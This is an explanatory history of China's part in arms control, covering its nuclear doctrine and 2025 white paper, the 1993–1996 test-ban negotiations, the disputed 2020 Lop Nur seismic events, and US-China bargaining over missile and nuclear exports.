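# China in arms control and AI governance negotiations

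## How China came to negotiate, and who speaks for it

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. It is one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. For most of its first two decades with the bomb, it stayed outside arms control and criticised it. From the 1980s it joined the standing negotiating bodies, signed most of the large multilateral treaties, and bargained with the United States over nuclear tests, sensitive exports, military hotlines and commercial hacking. It has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces. Since 2023 China and the United States have also talked about artificial intelligence.

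### Limits, risk reduction and what binds a state

Arms control covers agreed limits on weapons and agreed measures that make their use by mistake less likely. New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each country at 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026. Measures to prevent mistaken use, known as risk reduction, don't limit the number of weapons. *From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) paper, gives the examples of advance notice of missile launches and round-the-clock centres through which governments pass urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, American officials used their centre to assure the Kremlin that the US alert was not aimed at Russia. China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia. It has none with the United States, but it voluntarily notified Washington of long-range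 missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its commitments, using satellites, seismic stations, data exchanges and on-site inspectors. Limits depend heavily on it, because a cap on missiles is worth little if nobody can count them. A launch notice needs little separate verification, because the launch itself largely confirms it.

China accepts some international inspections. By the government's own count, it had received 701 under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites (State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, 2025). Chemical plants are much easier to open to foreigners than missile silos. In *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, Nancy Gallagher (2019) finds a consensus among Chinese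 experts that verification is an integral part of any treaty. They resist demands for openness outside a treaty, and they worry that states with better intelligence services will use inspections to spy.

How far a negotiated result binds China depends on the forum. Talks between two governments can end in a binding agreement or a non-binding political statement. In 1998 China and the United States declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, but no legislature ratified the declaration and neither side can verify the other's compliance. In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It has no more legal force than the 1998 declaration.

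Governments at a treaty conference usually agree on a text by consensus, so any one of them can block it. A state takes on the treaty's full obligations only when it ratifies or accedes. A state that has signed but not ratified is obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it.

In autumn 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted resolutions on military AI and on AI in nuclear command. They won overwhelming approval despite American and Russian opposition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so the states that voted for these took on no legal duty. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but China has a veto there.

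### From critic to party, 1958 to 1992

China objected to arms control before it had nuclear weapons. Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in 1955, during a confrontation with Taiwan over two offshore islands that the United States had pledged to defend with nuclear weapons. Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Gallagher explains that Chinese leaders assumed a ban on tests but not on the weapons themselves was mainly meant to stop other countries from acquiring them. China had no standing to object because Taiwan then held its seat at the United Nations. When the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, outlawing tests everywhere except underground, China denounced it and continued its weapons programme.

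China first tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. At the same time, the government promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit on abolishing them. Four years later it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty would have allowed China to keep its weapons. Its stated objection was that the treaty let five countries stay armed while requiring all others to forgo nuclear weapons permanently.

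China took over the UN seat in 1971 and gave its first disarmament speech to the General Assembly that year. It joined the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates multilateral treaties, in 1980. To staff its delegations, China had to train specialists, who met foreign scientists and officers. Deng Xiaoping had meanwhile judged a large war unlikely for the next 20 years and turned the country towards economic growth. Military spending fell from 4.6 to 2.1 percent of national product between 1978 and 1984.

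In 1982 China said that if the two superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join negotiations on further cuts. Washington and Moscow have since reduced their stockpiles by far more than half, but neither stopped improving its weapons, so China and the two powers can each cite the terms in their own favour. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, in 1984.

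China acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. One explanation for the timing is that China's nuclear industry was eager for American technology. The United States had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 but made treaty membership a condition of carrying it out in full. In *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, Wen Hsu (1999) leans towards this kind of explanation, arguing that China's need for foreign capital and know-how, combined with the conditions foreigners attached, nudged it towards international norms.

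Gallagher thinks the economic benefits were not enough to persuade China's leaders, and that they moved only after the superpowers had changed their own conduct. The superpowers declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won, agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to cut long-range weapons, and then withdrew tactical warheads from South Korea and from ships in the Pacific. Many developing countries had also signed by then, which weakened the complaint about discrimination.

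The dates fit her account, since the American offer had been open for seven years, but they also fit others. France joined in the same year, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Accession also did not require China to give up any warheads. The treaty restricted what China could help other countries to do and committed it to pursue disarmament talks in good faith, but set no numbers or dates. China's accession in 1992 is therefore decent evidence that it will accept rules on nuclear commerce, but weak evidence about whether it will accept limits on its own forces.

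### No first use, the minimum force and who must cut first

China's official nuclear doctrine starts from its 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, and never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. The government points out that it has stationed no nuclear weapons abroad and offers no ally a nuclear umbrella. It treats the pledge as arms control in its own right and has proposed that all five recognised nuclear powers adopt it by treaty.

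American officials have mostly dismissed such pledges as propaganda. They have a precedent in the Soviet Union, which made the same promise in 1982 and did not change its operational plans to match. Gallagher argues that the disagreement is about more than China's sincerity. Chinese negotiators put most value on declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while American negotiators want limits on capabilities, detailed verification and openness about what each side owns, so each tends to discount what the other offers. This seems right as a description of the two traditions, but a practical problem remains, because a government can reverse a declaration at once but would need years to rebuild dismantled missiles.

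China also commits to keeping its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level that national security requires, but no official text gives a number. That minimum depends on what an adversary can do, so it can rise when American missile defences improve, without any change in doctrine. The government can therefore describe its policy as constant even though US Defense Department estimates, cited in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), put the stockpile at 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. Gallagher's 2019 statement that China had "not (yet)" undertaken a major build-up is now out of date. She attributed the lack of a build-up partly to China's confidence that its forces could survive an attack.

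Lastly, China holds that the countries with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, bear a "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament and must make deep cuts before others join. Its final goal is the complete prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons. Xi repeated that goal in front of Trump and Putin at Shenzhen. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out that his wording goes back at least to his predecessor Jiang Zemin in 1999.

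### What the 2025 white paper changed

The State Council Information Office, which publishes the government's policy papers, has issued three white papers on arms control, in 1995, 2005 and November 2025. The 2025 paper is the current official statement. It keeps the structure of the doctrine in *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005) but changes several parts.

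| Subject | State Council Information Office, 2005 | State Council Information Office, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the nuclear force | "Utmost restraint"; the words "minimum level" describe the armed forces as a whole | "Utmost restraint", and nuclear capabilities at the "minimum level" |
| Purpose of the force | Self-defence | Self-defence and "overall global strategic stability" |
| Capabilities | None listed | Early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response, survivability |
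| Who cuts first | "The two countries" with the largest arsenals | "Countries" with the largest arsenals |
| When the others join | No statement | All nuclear states, "when conditions are ripe" |
| Newer technology | Outer space | Outer space, cyberspace, military AI |
| Korean Peninsula | Supports denuclearisation | Supports a political settlement; no mention of denuclearisation |

Sabine Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compares all three papers and finds that each repeats the intention to keep nuclear forces at the minimum level. The 2005 text does not quite support this, as the first row shows. But she is right on her larger point, that the chapter on emerging fields is the biggest change and that the government uses it to claim a part in writing rules where few yet exist. On military AI, the government asks that humans keep control of weapons systems and bear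 final responsibility, and that the United Nations be the forum for governance. It also objects to technology barriers that keep developing countries out, which is a complaint about export controls.

The sentence about ripe conditions is a weaker sign that China will negotiate than it may seem. In 1982 China's terms were that the United States and the Soviet Union halve their arsenals and stop three specific activities. Its 2025 terms give no figure, so no American or Russian reduction could oblige China to negotiate.

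Readers outside China disagree about the rest. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, stresses that the white paper neither acknowledges the build-up nor explains its logic. He notes that its wording on early warning and rapid response is close to, but does not confirm, a Pentagon claim that China wants to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Robert Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, is more sympathetic. He reads the list of capabilities as a tacit admission of an expansion meant to guarantee that China could strike back after an attack, and suggests that a government more confident of this ability may accept more voluntary risk reduction.

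The text partly supports Rust. In the official view, transparency must be voluntary and should mainly concern intentions and policies, and no single set of risk-reduction measures suits every nuclear state. The drafters also put preventing crises ahead of managing them, and call it hypocritical to provoke confrontation while asking for ways to contain it. If an American team proposes a hotline, Chinese negotiators are likely to raise alliances and missile deployments first.

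### Who negotiates

The Foreign Ministry conducts the talks. Until 1997 its department for international organisations supplied most of the representatives in Geneva. That autumn the ministry created a department for arms control and disarmament, under the former disarmament ambassador Sha Zukang. According to Hsu, its job was to build consensus among the agencies, settle an official position and negotiate treaties. The ministry describes the department's work in much the same way today, saying that it organises policy and negotiations and works "with other departments" on cases. The current director general, Sun Xiaobo, also appears as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, so the same official covers nuclear treaties and AI diplomacy.

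The People's Liberation Army, not the diplomats, controls the weapons. It answers to the Central Military Commission, through which the party leadership commands the armed forces. The commission takes no orders from the State Council, the parallel body that includes the Foreign Ministry. Much of the technical knowledge has been in a third place, the nuclear weapons laboratories. Hsu, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Sandia who took part in exchanges with Chinese scientists, considered the experts in China's nuclear establishment the only group in the country with a solid grasp of both the strategy and the physics. General Qian Shaojun, a former commander of the Lop Nur test site, oversaw the military's main arms control office. Laboratory scientists advised the delegation in the test-ban talks.

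These bodies shared little with one another. Hsu called them "stove-piped", with each run tightly from the top. His best example is a proposed treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. Military experts were very interested in the idea but had little access to the production plants or to data about them, because a state company, the China National Nuclear Corporation, controlled both. As far as Hsu could tell, the company was doing no serious work on the treaty, so a well-prepared delegation would have needed people from both the military and the company.

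Export controls followed the same pattern. According to the government's 2005 white paper, the defence-industry commission licensed nuclear exports and the Commerce Ministry licensed most dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. They brought in the Foreign Ministry when an item affected foreign policy. Diplomats who promised restraint therefore depended on other agencies to carry it out.

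Hsu was writing in 1999, partly from private conversations, and the army has since reorganised its equipment and research bodies. Authority is still divided, though, and for AI it is divided among more agencies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates what public AI services may produce, the Ministry of Science and Technology steers research, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the companies and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment.

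The ministries a delegation's members come from are therefore a fair guide to its mandate. Diplomats alone can discuss principles and the wording of a statement. If regulators join them, they can probably also discuss testing rules or reports of accidents at civilian firms. If no delegate reports to the Central Military Commission, the delegation will most likely respond to questions about AI in weapons or nuclear command with a prepared position, unless the army has approved a fuller answer beforehand.

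## The nuclear test ban negotiations, 1993 to 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was the first important multilateral disarmament treaty that China helped to negotiate from beginning to end. Sha Zukang, who arrived in Geneva as ambassador after the talks had begun, led the Chinese delegation of diplomats and soldiers. Its verification experts included Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel in the army's armaments bureaucracy and later the author of *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999).

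The most detailed history is Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign before reporting on the talks from Geneva for a group of British organisations. She interviewed both Sha and Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator. Her sympathies are with a complete ban. Her account of the five nuclear powers' private meetings depends on leaks and later recollections.

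### Testing while negotiating

On 5 October 1993 China promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". When negotiations opened in January 1994, the other four nuclear powers had stopped testing, while China continued to test about two devices a year. Its delegates often complained of being rushed and repeated the 1996 date to make clear that they did not want a treaty any earlier. In mid-1994 the Mexican chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch, wanted to present a complete draft so that the treaty could be ready by April 1995. China, France and Britain opposed this, and he dropped the plan. Johnson infers that China's nuclear and military establishments were not yet ready to stop testing.

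In April and May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York to decide how long to extend it, since its initial 25-year term was ending. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha says he had worked with American officials for almost three years towards an indefinite extension, but learned around the time he reached New York that Beijing had decided to support only another 25 years.

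Sha says he then persuaded his government to reverse its decision. He argued that almost 100 of the 178 parties already sponsored indefinite extension, enough to pass it, and that many of them were developing countries China did not want to oppose. He also argued that a fixed term would signal to other governments that they could lawfully build nuclear weapons once it ended. Sha is the only witness, his account makes him look good, and he misdates China's accession to the treaty by a year. But if he is roughly right, China's chief negotiator did not know his instructions until the last moment and could still get them changed.

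The conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May, called for a test ban by 1996, and asked the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" in the meantime. Four days later, China set off an explosion of 85 to 110 kilotons at its Lop Nur test site. According to Johnson, the Chinese military had planned the test for early May, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for delaying it.

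China carried out its last acknowledged test in late July 1996 and declared a moratorium. Zou's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* explains that the moratorium was meant partly to raise confidence that China would sign on schedule and partly to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards nuclear reductions. The timetable had allowed China almost three more years of testing after its promise of October 1993.

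### How small an explosion the treaty would allow

At first the nuclear powers discussed among themselves which very small explosions the treaty should permit. The United States wanted a limit equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of high explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China refused to bargain over figures, but negotiators understood that it would favour a threshold of around 500 tonnes if there had to be one.

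In public, China asked for a text without loopholes that would ban any weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy". It feared that countries with more advanced technology would use permitted experiments to keep improving their weapons. Many non-nuclear states shared this worry.

France and the United States accepted a limit of zero in August 1995, after worldwide protests against renewed French testing and an American campaign against any threshold. By the end of March 1996, China had dropped its phrase about nuclear energy and accepted Australian wording, which bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The negotiators understood this to mean zero yield, the limit China had publicly asked for. China had also sought a precise definition of a nuclear explosion, but the treaty does not define the term.

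### Peaceful explosions

China's original formula covered only weapon tests because China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Sha argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried such explosions and abandoned them. The explosions had brought few if any economic benefits and had raised worries about the environment. A senior Chinese general acknowledged this record to the negotiating committee but said it was not a good enough reason for a ban.

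Almost every other delegation objected that a nuclear device for moving earth is essentially indistinguishable from a bomb. China offered to restrict the right to conduct peaceful explosions to the recognised nuclear powers, under international monitoring. India then proposed adding any state that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, which meant India, because of its 1974 test. This made the exemption harder for China to defend, because it did not want to help India gain recognition as a nuclear power. Even Pakistan, China's close partner, opposed the exemption.

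China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Most delegations had assumed it planned to trade this demand for something else, but they became less sure as Beijing kept committing effort and prestige to it. In February 1996 Iran proposed letting a four-fifths majority of the treaty's members approve a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances. Several governments were interested until campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify further research.

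China changed its position on 6 June 1996, when Sha said it could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada, which opposed such explosions, worked with the Chinese delegation on a compromise, and the chairman put it into his draft of 28 June. Under the compromise, any member can ask a review conference, which may meet every ten years, to consider permitting peaceful explosions. The conference must agree by consensus, and the members must then amend the treaty, also by consensus, so one objection at either stage blocks the change.

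China spent more than two years defending an exemption, then accepted a procedure that will almost certainly never lead to one. The procedure let Beijing say the question remained open, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes the review clause in its short account of the treaty.

### No first use

China also wanted the other nuclear powers to join its no-first-use pledge. It presented a draft treaty to all four in January 1994, the month the test ban talks began, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. That September, China and Russia agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or target each other with strategic weapons. The United States, Britain and France did not join them, and the test ban treaty contains no promise about the use of nuclear weapons.

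The demand repeated Chinese doctrine, but it also reflected the limits of a test ban, which slows the development of new weapons but does not address the threat from existing ones. China's rivals had far more of those than China did. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made a similar request in a later statement on the treaty. However, China signed without any such promise, so the demand was not a condition of agreement.

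### Whose intelligence counts as evidence

The treaty provides for a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The United States wanted members to be able to add information from their own satellites and other intelligence sources when requesting an inspection. It cited Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme was discovered only in 1991 despite international inspections.

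China wanted to exclude national intelligence altogether. Sha said that the United States had given itself a mandate as a "world police", and both China and Pakistan claimed to have been victims of false American intelligence. In September 1995 China declared that it would not accept inspections triggered by national intelligence.

China's objection was mostly about who controlled the information. Earlier in the talks, it had wanted the international monitoring system to include satellites, whose results all members could have used. Many developing countries shared its concern that a few states with large intelligence services would decide who came under suspicion.

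Other delegations sought a compromise. France suggested giving national data less weight than data from the treaty's network, and Russia wanted to rule out intercepted communications and human spies. Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, by then the chairman, produced a draft in June that allowed national information, as the United States wanted, if its collection was consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Delegates understood this condition to exclude espionage. Ramaker also reassured China by putting on record that verification must rest on objective information and respect sovereignty.

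### Thirty votes out of 51

Since the Americans had largely won the argument over evidence, the rules for starting an inspection mattered more. Inspectors would look for things that disappear quickly, such as small aftershocks and escaping xenon gas, so the United States wanted fast access. China proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. It worried about frivolous requests and about inspectors spying.

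The treaty organisation's Executive Council, which has 51 member states, decides whether to approve an inspection. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 required a simple majority for approval. Sha replied that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, not procedure, and should need at least a two-thirds majority. When the June draft kept the simple majority, he said China could not sign it.

Johnson reports that Sha then insisted on bilateral talks with the United States and lowered his demand to three-fifths after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept that figure. Ledogar acknowledged China's fear of being outnumbered by the United States and its allies, though he did not share it. India was already backing out, and the Americans did not want to lose China too. They agreed to "at least 30 affirmative votes", the only substantive change to the June text.

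The rule counts only votes in favour, so an abstention or absence helps the suspected state as much as a vote against. The figures below are calculated from the size of the Council.

| Rule | Votes needed to start an inspection | Members who must withhold support to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, in Ramaker's drafts | 26 | 26 |
| Final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| Exactly three-fifths | 31 | 21 |
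| Two-thirds, China's first demand | 34 | 18 |

If the United States requested an inspection in China while China sat on the Council, China would need 21 other members to vote no, abstain or stay away to block the request. Under China's original proposal, it would have needed only 17. The treaty gives North America and Western Europe ten seats and Eastern Europe seven. If all 17 of those members backed the request, the United States would still need 13 votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific. With a simple majority, it would have needed nine.

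Four extra votes are a modest gain for China, but they have to come from governments it is more likely to influence. Unlike in the Security Council, China has no veto. It also lost most of the argument about delay, because the treaty allows no more than a week between a request and the inspectors' arrival. Once they arrive, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Executive Council votes to end it early. Drilling for evidence requires separate approval, and the host can shield sensitive sites unrelated to the suspected test.

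### Entry into force, and what China gave up

*China and the CTBT Negotiations* names only two issues on which China held out late in the talks. One was abuse of inspections, and the other was China's insistence that the treaty take full effect only after every state capable of testing had joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel. The final text requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear capabilities. Sha defends the list as technical, based on data from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it lets any one of the 44 stop the treaty from taking full effect.

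India refused to join and blocked agreement in Geneva, so supporters took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. China signed the treaty when it opened for signature two weeks later.

By then, the United States had conducted about 23 nuclear tests for every Chinese one, and the Soviet Union about 16. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* cites totals of 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France and 45 each for Britain and China. The American figure excludes another 24 tests held jointly with Britain.

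This gap matters after testing stops because weapons designers then rely on computer models and on experiments that produce no nuclear yield, and they check both against old test results. China had fewer results to work with, which probably made it harder to introduce a new warhead with confidence. The United States also backed its signature with a well-funded programme to maintain its weapons without explosions. An opinion article in China Daily (2014) claims that Washington's real aim was to lock in the superiority of its arsenal. Whatever the aim, the ban froze the two countries' test records at very unequal levels. China's restraint in 1996 was a larger concession than its accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been.

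China has not ratified the treaty. The article in China Daily blames American behaviour for this and predicts that China would "definitely follow" if the United States ratified first. Ledogar appeared at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's final hearing on the treaty in 1999, but the Senate rejected it that October. The United States has not ratified it since, so the prediction remains untested.

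Ratification by China alone would not bring the treaty into force. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, counted eight missing ratifications, from China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, bringing the total to nine. If China ratified now, it would give up leverage without gaining the right to have anyone inspected. It has little to lose by waiting as long as the United States has not ratified either. In his Wilson Center interview, Sha said that the ban already applied in practice to all five nuclear powers and that the danger of a violation was "rather small".

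### The seismic events of June 2020

The United States now claims that China has broken the ban. On 17 February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. He said the signal did not match mining or an earthquake and was what one would expect from a nuclear test, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. American officials had first made the accusation at an international conference earlier that month. One of them, Thomas DiNanno, called the 2020 event a "yield-producing" explosion that the Chinese army had tried to hide, NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports.

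The alleged method of concealment is called decoupling. Testers set off the device inside a large underground cavity, where the empty space weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. Distant instruments then record a much smaller event than they would if the same device were packed tightly into a tunnel.

Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, called the charge entirely unfounded and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

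The station, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, belongs to the treaty's monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said this data alone could not establish their cause. The network can detect events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far below that level, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ công bố chi tiết mới về cáo buộc Trung Quốc thử*. Yeaw described a single explosion, which leaves the second event unexplained. He said he had seen additional data, but the reports of his speech do not identify it.

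The public evidence therefore does not establish whether China conducted a test. Tests smaller than Floyd's figure could still take place, but the network cannot reliably identify them. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment directly to the accusation against China. The experiment suggests that American specialists still see room for doubt about signals of this kind, but it is not evidence of what happened in 2020.

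An inspection at Lop Nur might have helped if it had taken place within days, but after six years any aftershocks and xenon would be long gone. The United States also cannot request an inspection or seek the 30 votes needed to approve one, because the Executive Council will not exist until the treaty enters into force. China could still invite foreign experts to the site, and the United States could publish the rest of its data.

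## Bargaining over missile and nuclear exports, 1991 to 2004

While its diplomats negotiated the test ban in Geneva, China was bargaining with the United States over the missiles and nuclear equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad. These talks had no conference or treaty text. Typically, American intelligence detected a sale, Washington threatened sanctions, and China made a promise with enough gaps to permit other sales. Evan Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), reconstructs the missile talks from interviews with mostly unnamed officials on both sides. He later developed it into the book *Reluctant Restraint*.

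### The missile suppliers' group and China's objections

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group of supplier countries set up in 1987. Its members follow common guidelines when they license exports, but the guidelines are not legally binding. They are strictest on complete missiles that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms or more at least 300 kilometres, which members should almost never sell. An annex lists the goods covered, including components and production equipment. In 1993 the members extended the guidelines to any missile intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever its range. Penalties came from a 1990 American law, which requires sanctions on foreign companies that sell controlled goods to countries outside the group.

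Chinese companies had strong reasons to sell. Deng Xiaoping's cuts in military spending in the 1980s forced the army and the arms factories to earn their own money. State missile designers responded by developing two missiles for export, the 600-kilometre-range M-9 and the shorter-range M-11. Poly Technologies, a company run by the army's General Staff, sold Saudi Arabia older missiles that the army was retiring, reportedly for close to $3 billion. Deng's son-in-law managed the company for many years, so the Foreign Ministry was in a poor position to restrain it.

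Chinese officials complained that they had no part in writing the guidelines. They also thought it unfair to restrict missiles, which China sold, but not strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers. Sha Zukang, the test ban negotiator, called a missile "a rather innocent sort of weapon" in 1999. The point about aircraft has some merit, since aircraft can often deliver a heavier load more accurately. But it is a reason to control aircraft too, and China did propose UN controls on all arms exports.

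China promised to follow the guidelines anyway, because Washington made this a condition for lifting sanctions. It did not join, partly because the army and the aerospace industry opposed membership. By the late 1990s some Foreign Ministry officials thought membership was inevitable but wanted to win as many concessions as possible first.

### The M-11 and the pledge of 1992

In 1990 American intelligence detected the sale of an M-11 training missile and launcher to Pakistan. China said the missile fell below the group's limits because its advertised range was 290 kilometres. But that range was for a payload of 800 kilograms, and the Americans calculated that the missile would fly more than 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms.

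President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies in June 1991. He also blocked exports of fast computers to China and new licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. The Reagan administration had opened the launch business to China in 1988, partly to give Chinese aerospace companies an alternative to selling missiles. Each launch earned $15 million to $30 million, and most of the customers were American, so Washington could bargain by granting or withholding licences.

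Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing in November 1991. It was the first public visit by a senior American official since the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and Deng Xiaoping wanted to end China's isolation. After the talks, Baker announced that China intended to adhere to the Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines and that they applied to both the M-9 and the M-11. China's Foreign Ministry said only that China "may consider observing" them. President Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng for a written commitment, and the United States lifted the sanctions after it arrived in February 1992.

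Baker told Congress that the Chinese had specifically agreed to cover both missiles, but years later he told Medeiros that there had been no agreement on the M-11. In his memoirs he recalls that the Chinese insisted on replacing "will observe" with "intends to observe", which he took as a tactful warning that part of their defence establishment might cheat.

### F-16s for Taiwan and new sanctions in 1993

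For most of 1992 China seemed to keep its word. It cancelled a contract to sell M-9s to Syria and held back the M-11s that Pakistan had ordered. In September Bush, who was behind in his campaign for re-election, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for $5.8 billion. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States had promised not to increase the quantity or quality of its arms sales to Taiwan and to reduce them gradually.

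In November 1992 China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for the F-16s. The timing fits, but the deal with Pakistan was at least two years older than the F-16 sale, so China might have delivered the missiles anyway. China denied shipping any missiles, so it never gave a reason.

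From then on, Chinese negotiators regularly linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. They said China would respect American security concerns when the United States respected China's. Some argued that if the United States could read the 1982 communiqué loosely, China could do the same with its missile pledge. Military officials compared Pakistan to Taiwan, saying that Chinese missiles helped Pakistan balance India just as American weapons helped Taiwan balance the mainland. American negotiators had come to discuss missiles, and for several years they had no authority to discuss Taiwan.

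In August 1993, the Clinton administration imposed sanctions that barred certain high-technology exports to ten Chinese companies. It based the sanctions on sales of missile components because the State Department thought there was insufficient evidence that China had sold complete missiles, which would have required heavier penalties. The CIA disagreed with the State Department's assessment. China denied breaking its pledge and threatened to reconsider it.

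The same summer, American officials accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Jiang Zemin, China's president, personally assured the American ambassador that there were none on board. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks before Chinese, American and Saudi inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. The United States did not apologise. According to Medeiros, this damaged American credibility with Chinese officials who had privately been inclined to believe the American intelligence.

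Washington tried to restart the missile talks by approving the sale of a supercomputer and exempting some satellites from the sanctions. The talks moved forward only after mid-1994, when Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on its human rights record. In a joint statement on 4 October 1994, the United States agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions, and China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. This wording settled the argument over the M-11 because it made the missile's advertised range irrelevant. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, nevertheless described the deal as history repeating itself.

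### Missile factories and ring magnets

The 1994 ban covered complete missiles, so Chinese companies sold the technology to make them. They reportedly supplied the blueprints and much of the equipment for a factory at Rawalpindi that produced a Pakistani version of the M-11. Iran received machine tools, gyroscopes and test equipment for a missile whose 180-kilometre range was below the group's limits. American officials worried that Iran could use the same equipment to build larger missiles.

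When they complained in 1995, China replied that it had accepted the guidelines but not the annex. This was a large gap, since the annex lists the components and equipment that the guidelines cover. A document published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, dates China's declaration on this point to October 1996. The State Department was inconsistent about whether China's commitment included the annex. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015) cites a 1996 department fact sheet that said it did. In 2000, a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress it did not.

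On nuclear exports, China had a treaty obligation as well as its promises to Washington. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1992, requires international inspection of the nuclear material and specialised equipment that members supply to countries without recognised nuclear weapons. Early in 1996, it emerged that a Chinese state company had sold ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, to a laboratory in Pakistan that was closed to international inspectors. The Clinton administration considered sanctions but settled for China's public promise, made on 11 May 1996, not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection.

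This promise also had a gap because it applied to individual facilities. China could keep building an inspected power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan even though other Pakistani plants that served the weapons programme remained closed to inspectors. China's compliance was also in doubt. The CIA director reported that China was the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the promise. In 1998 the American arms control agency still found "some contacts" between Chinese organisations and that programme.

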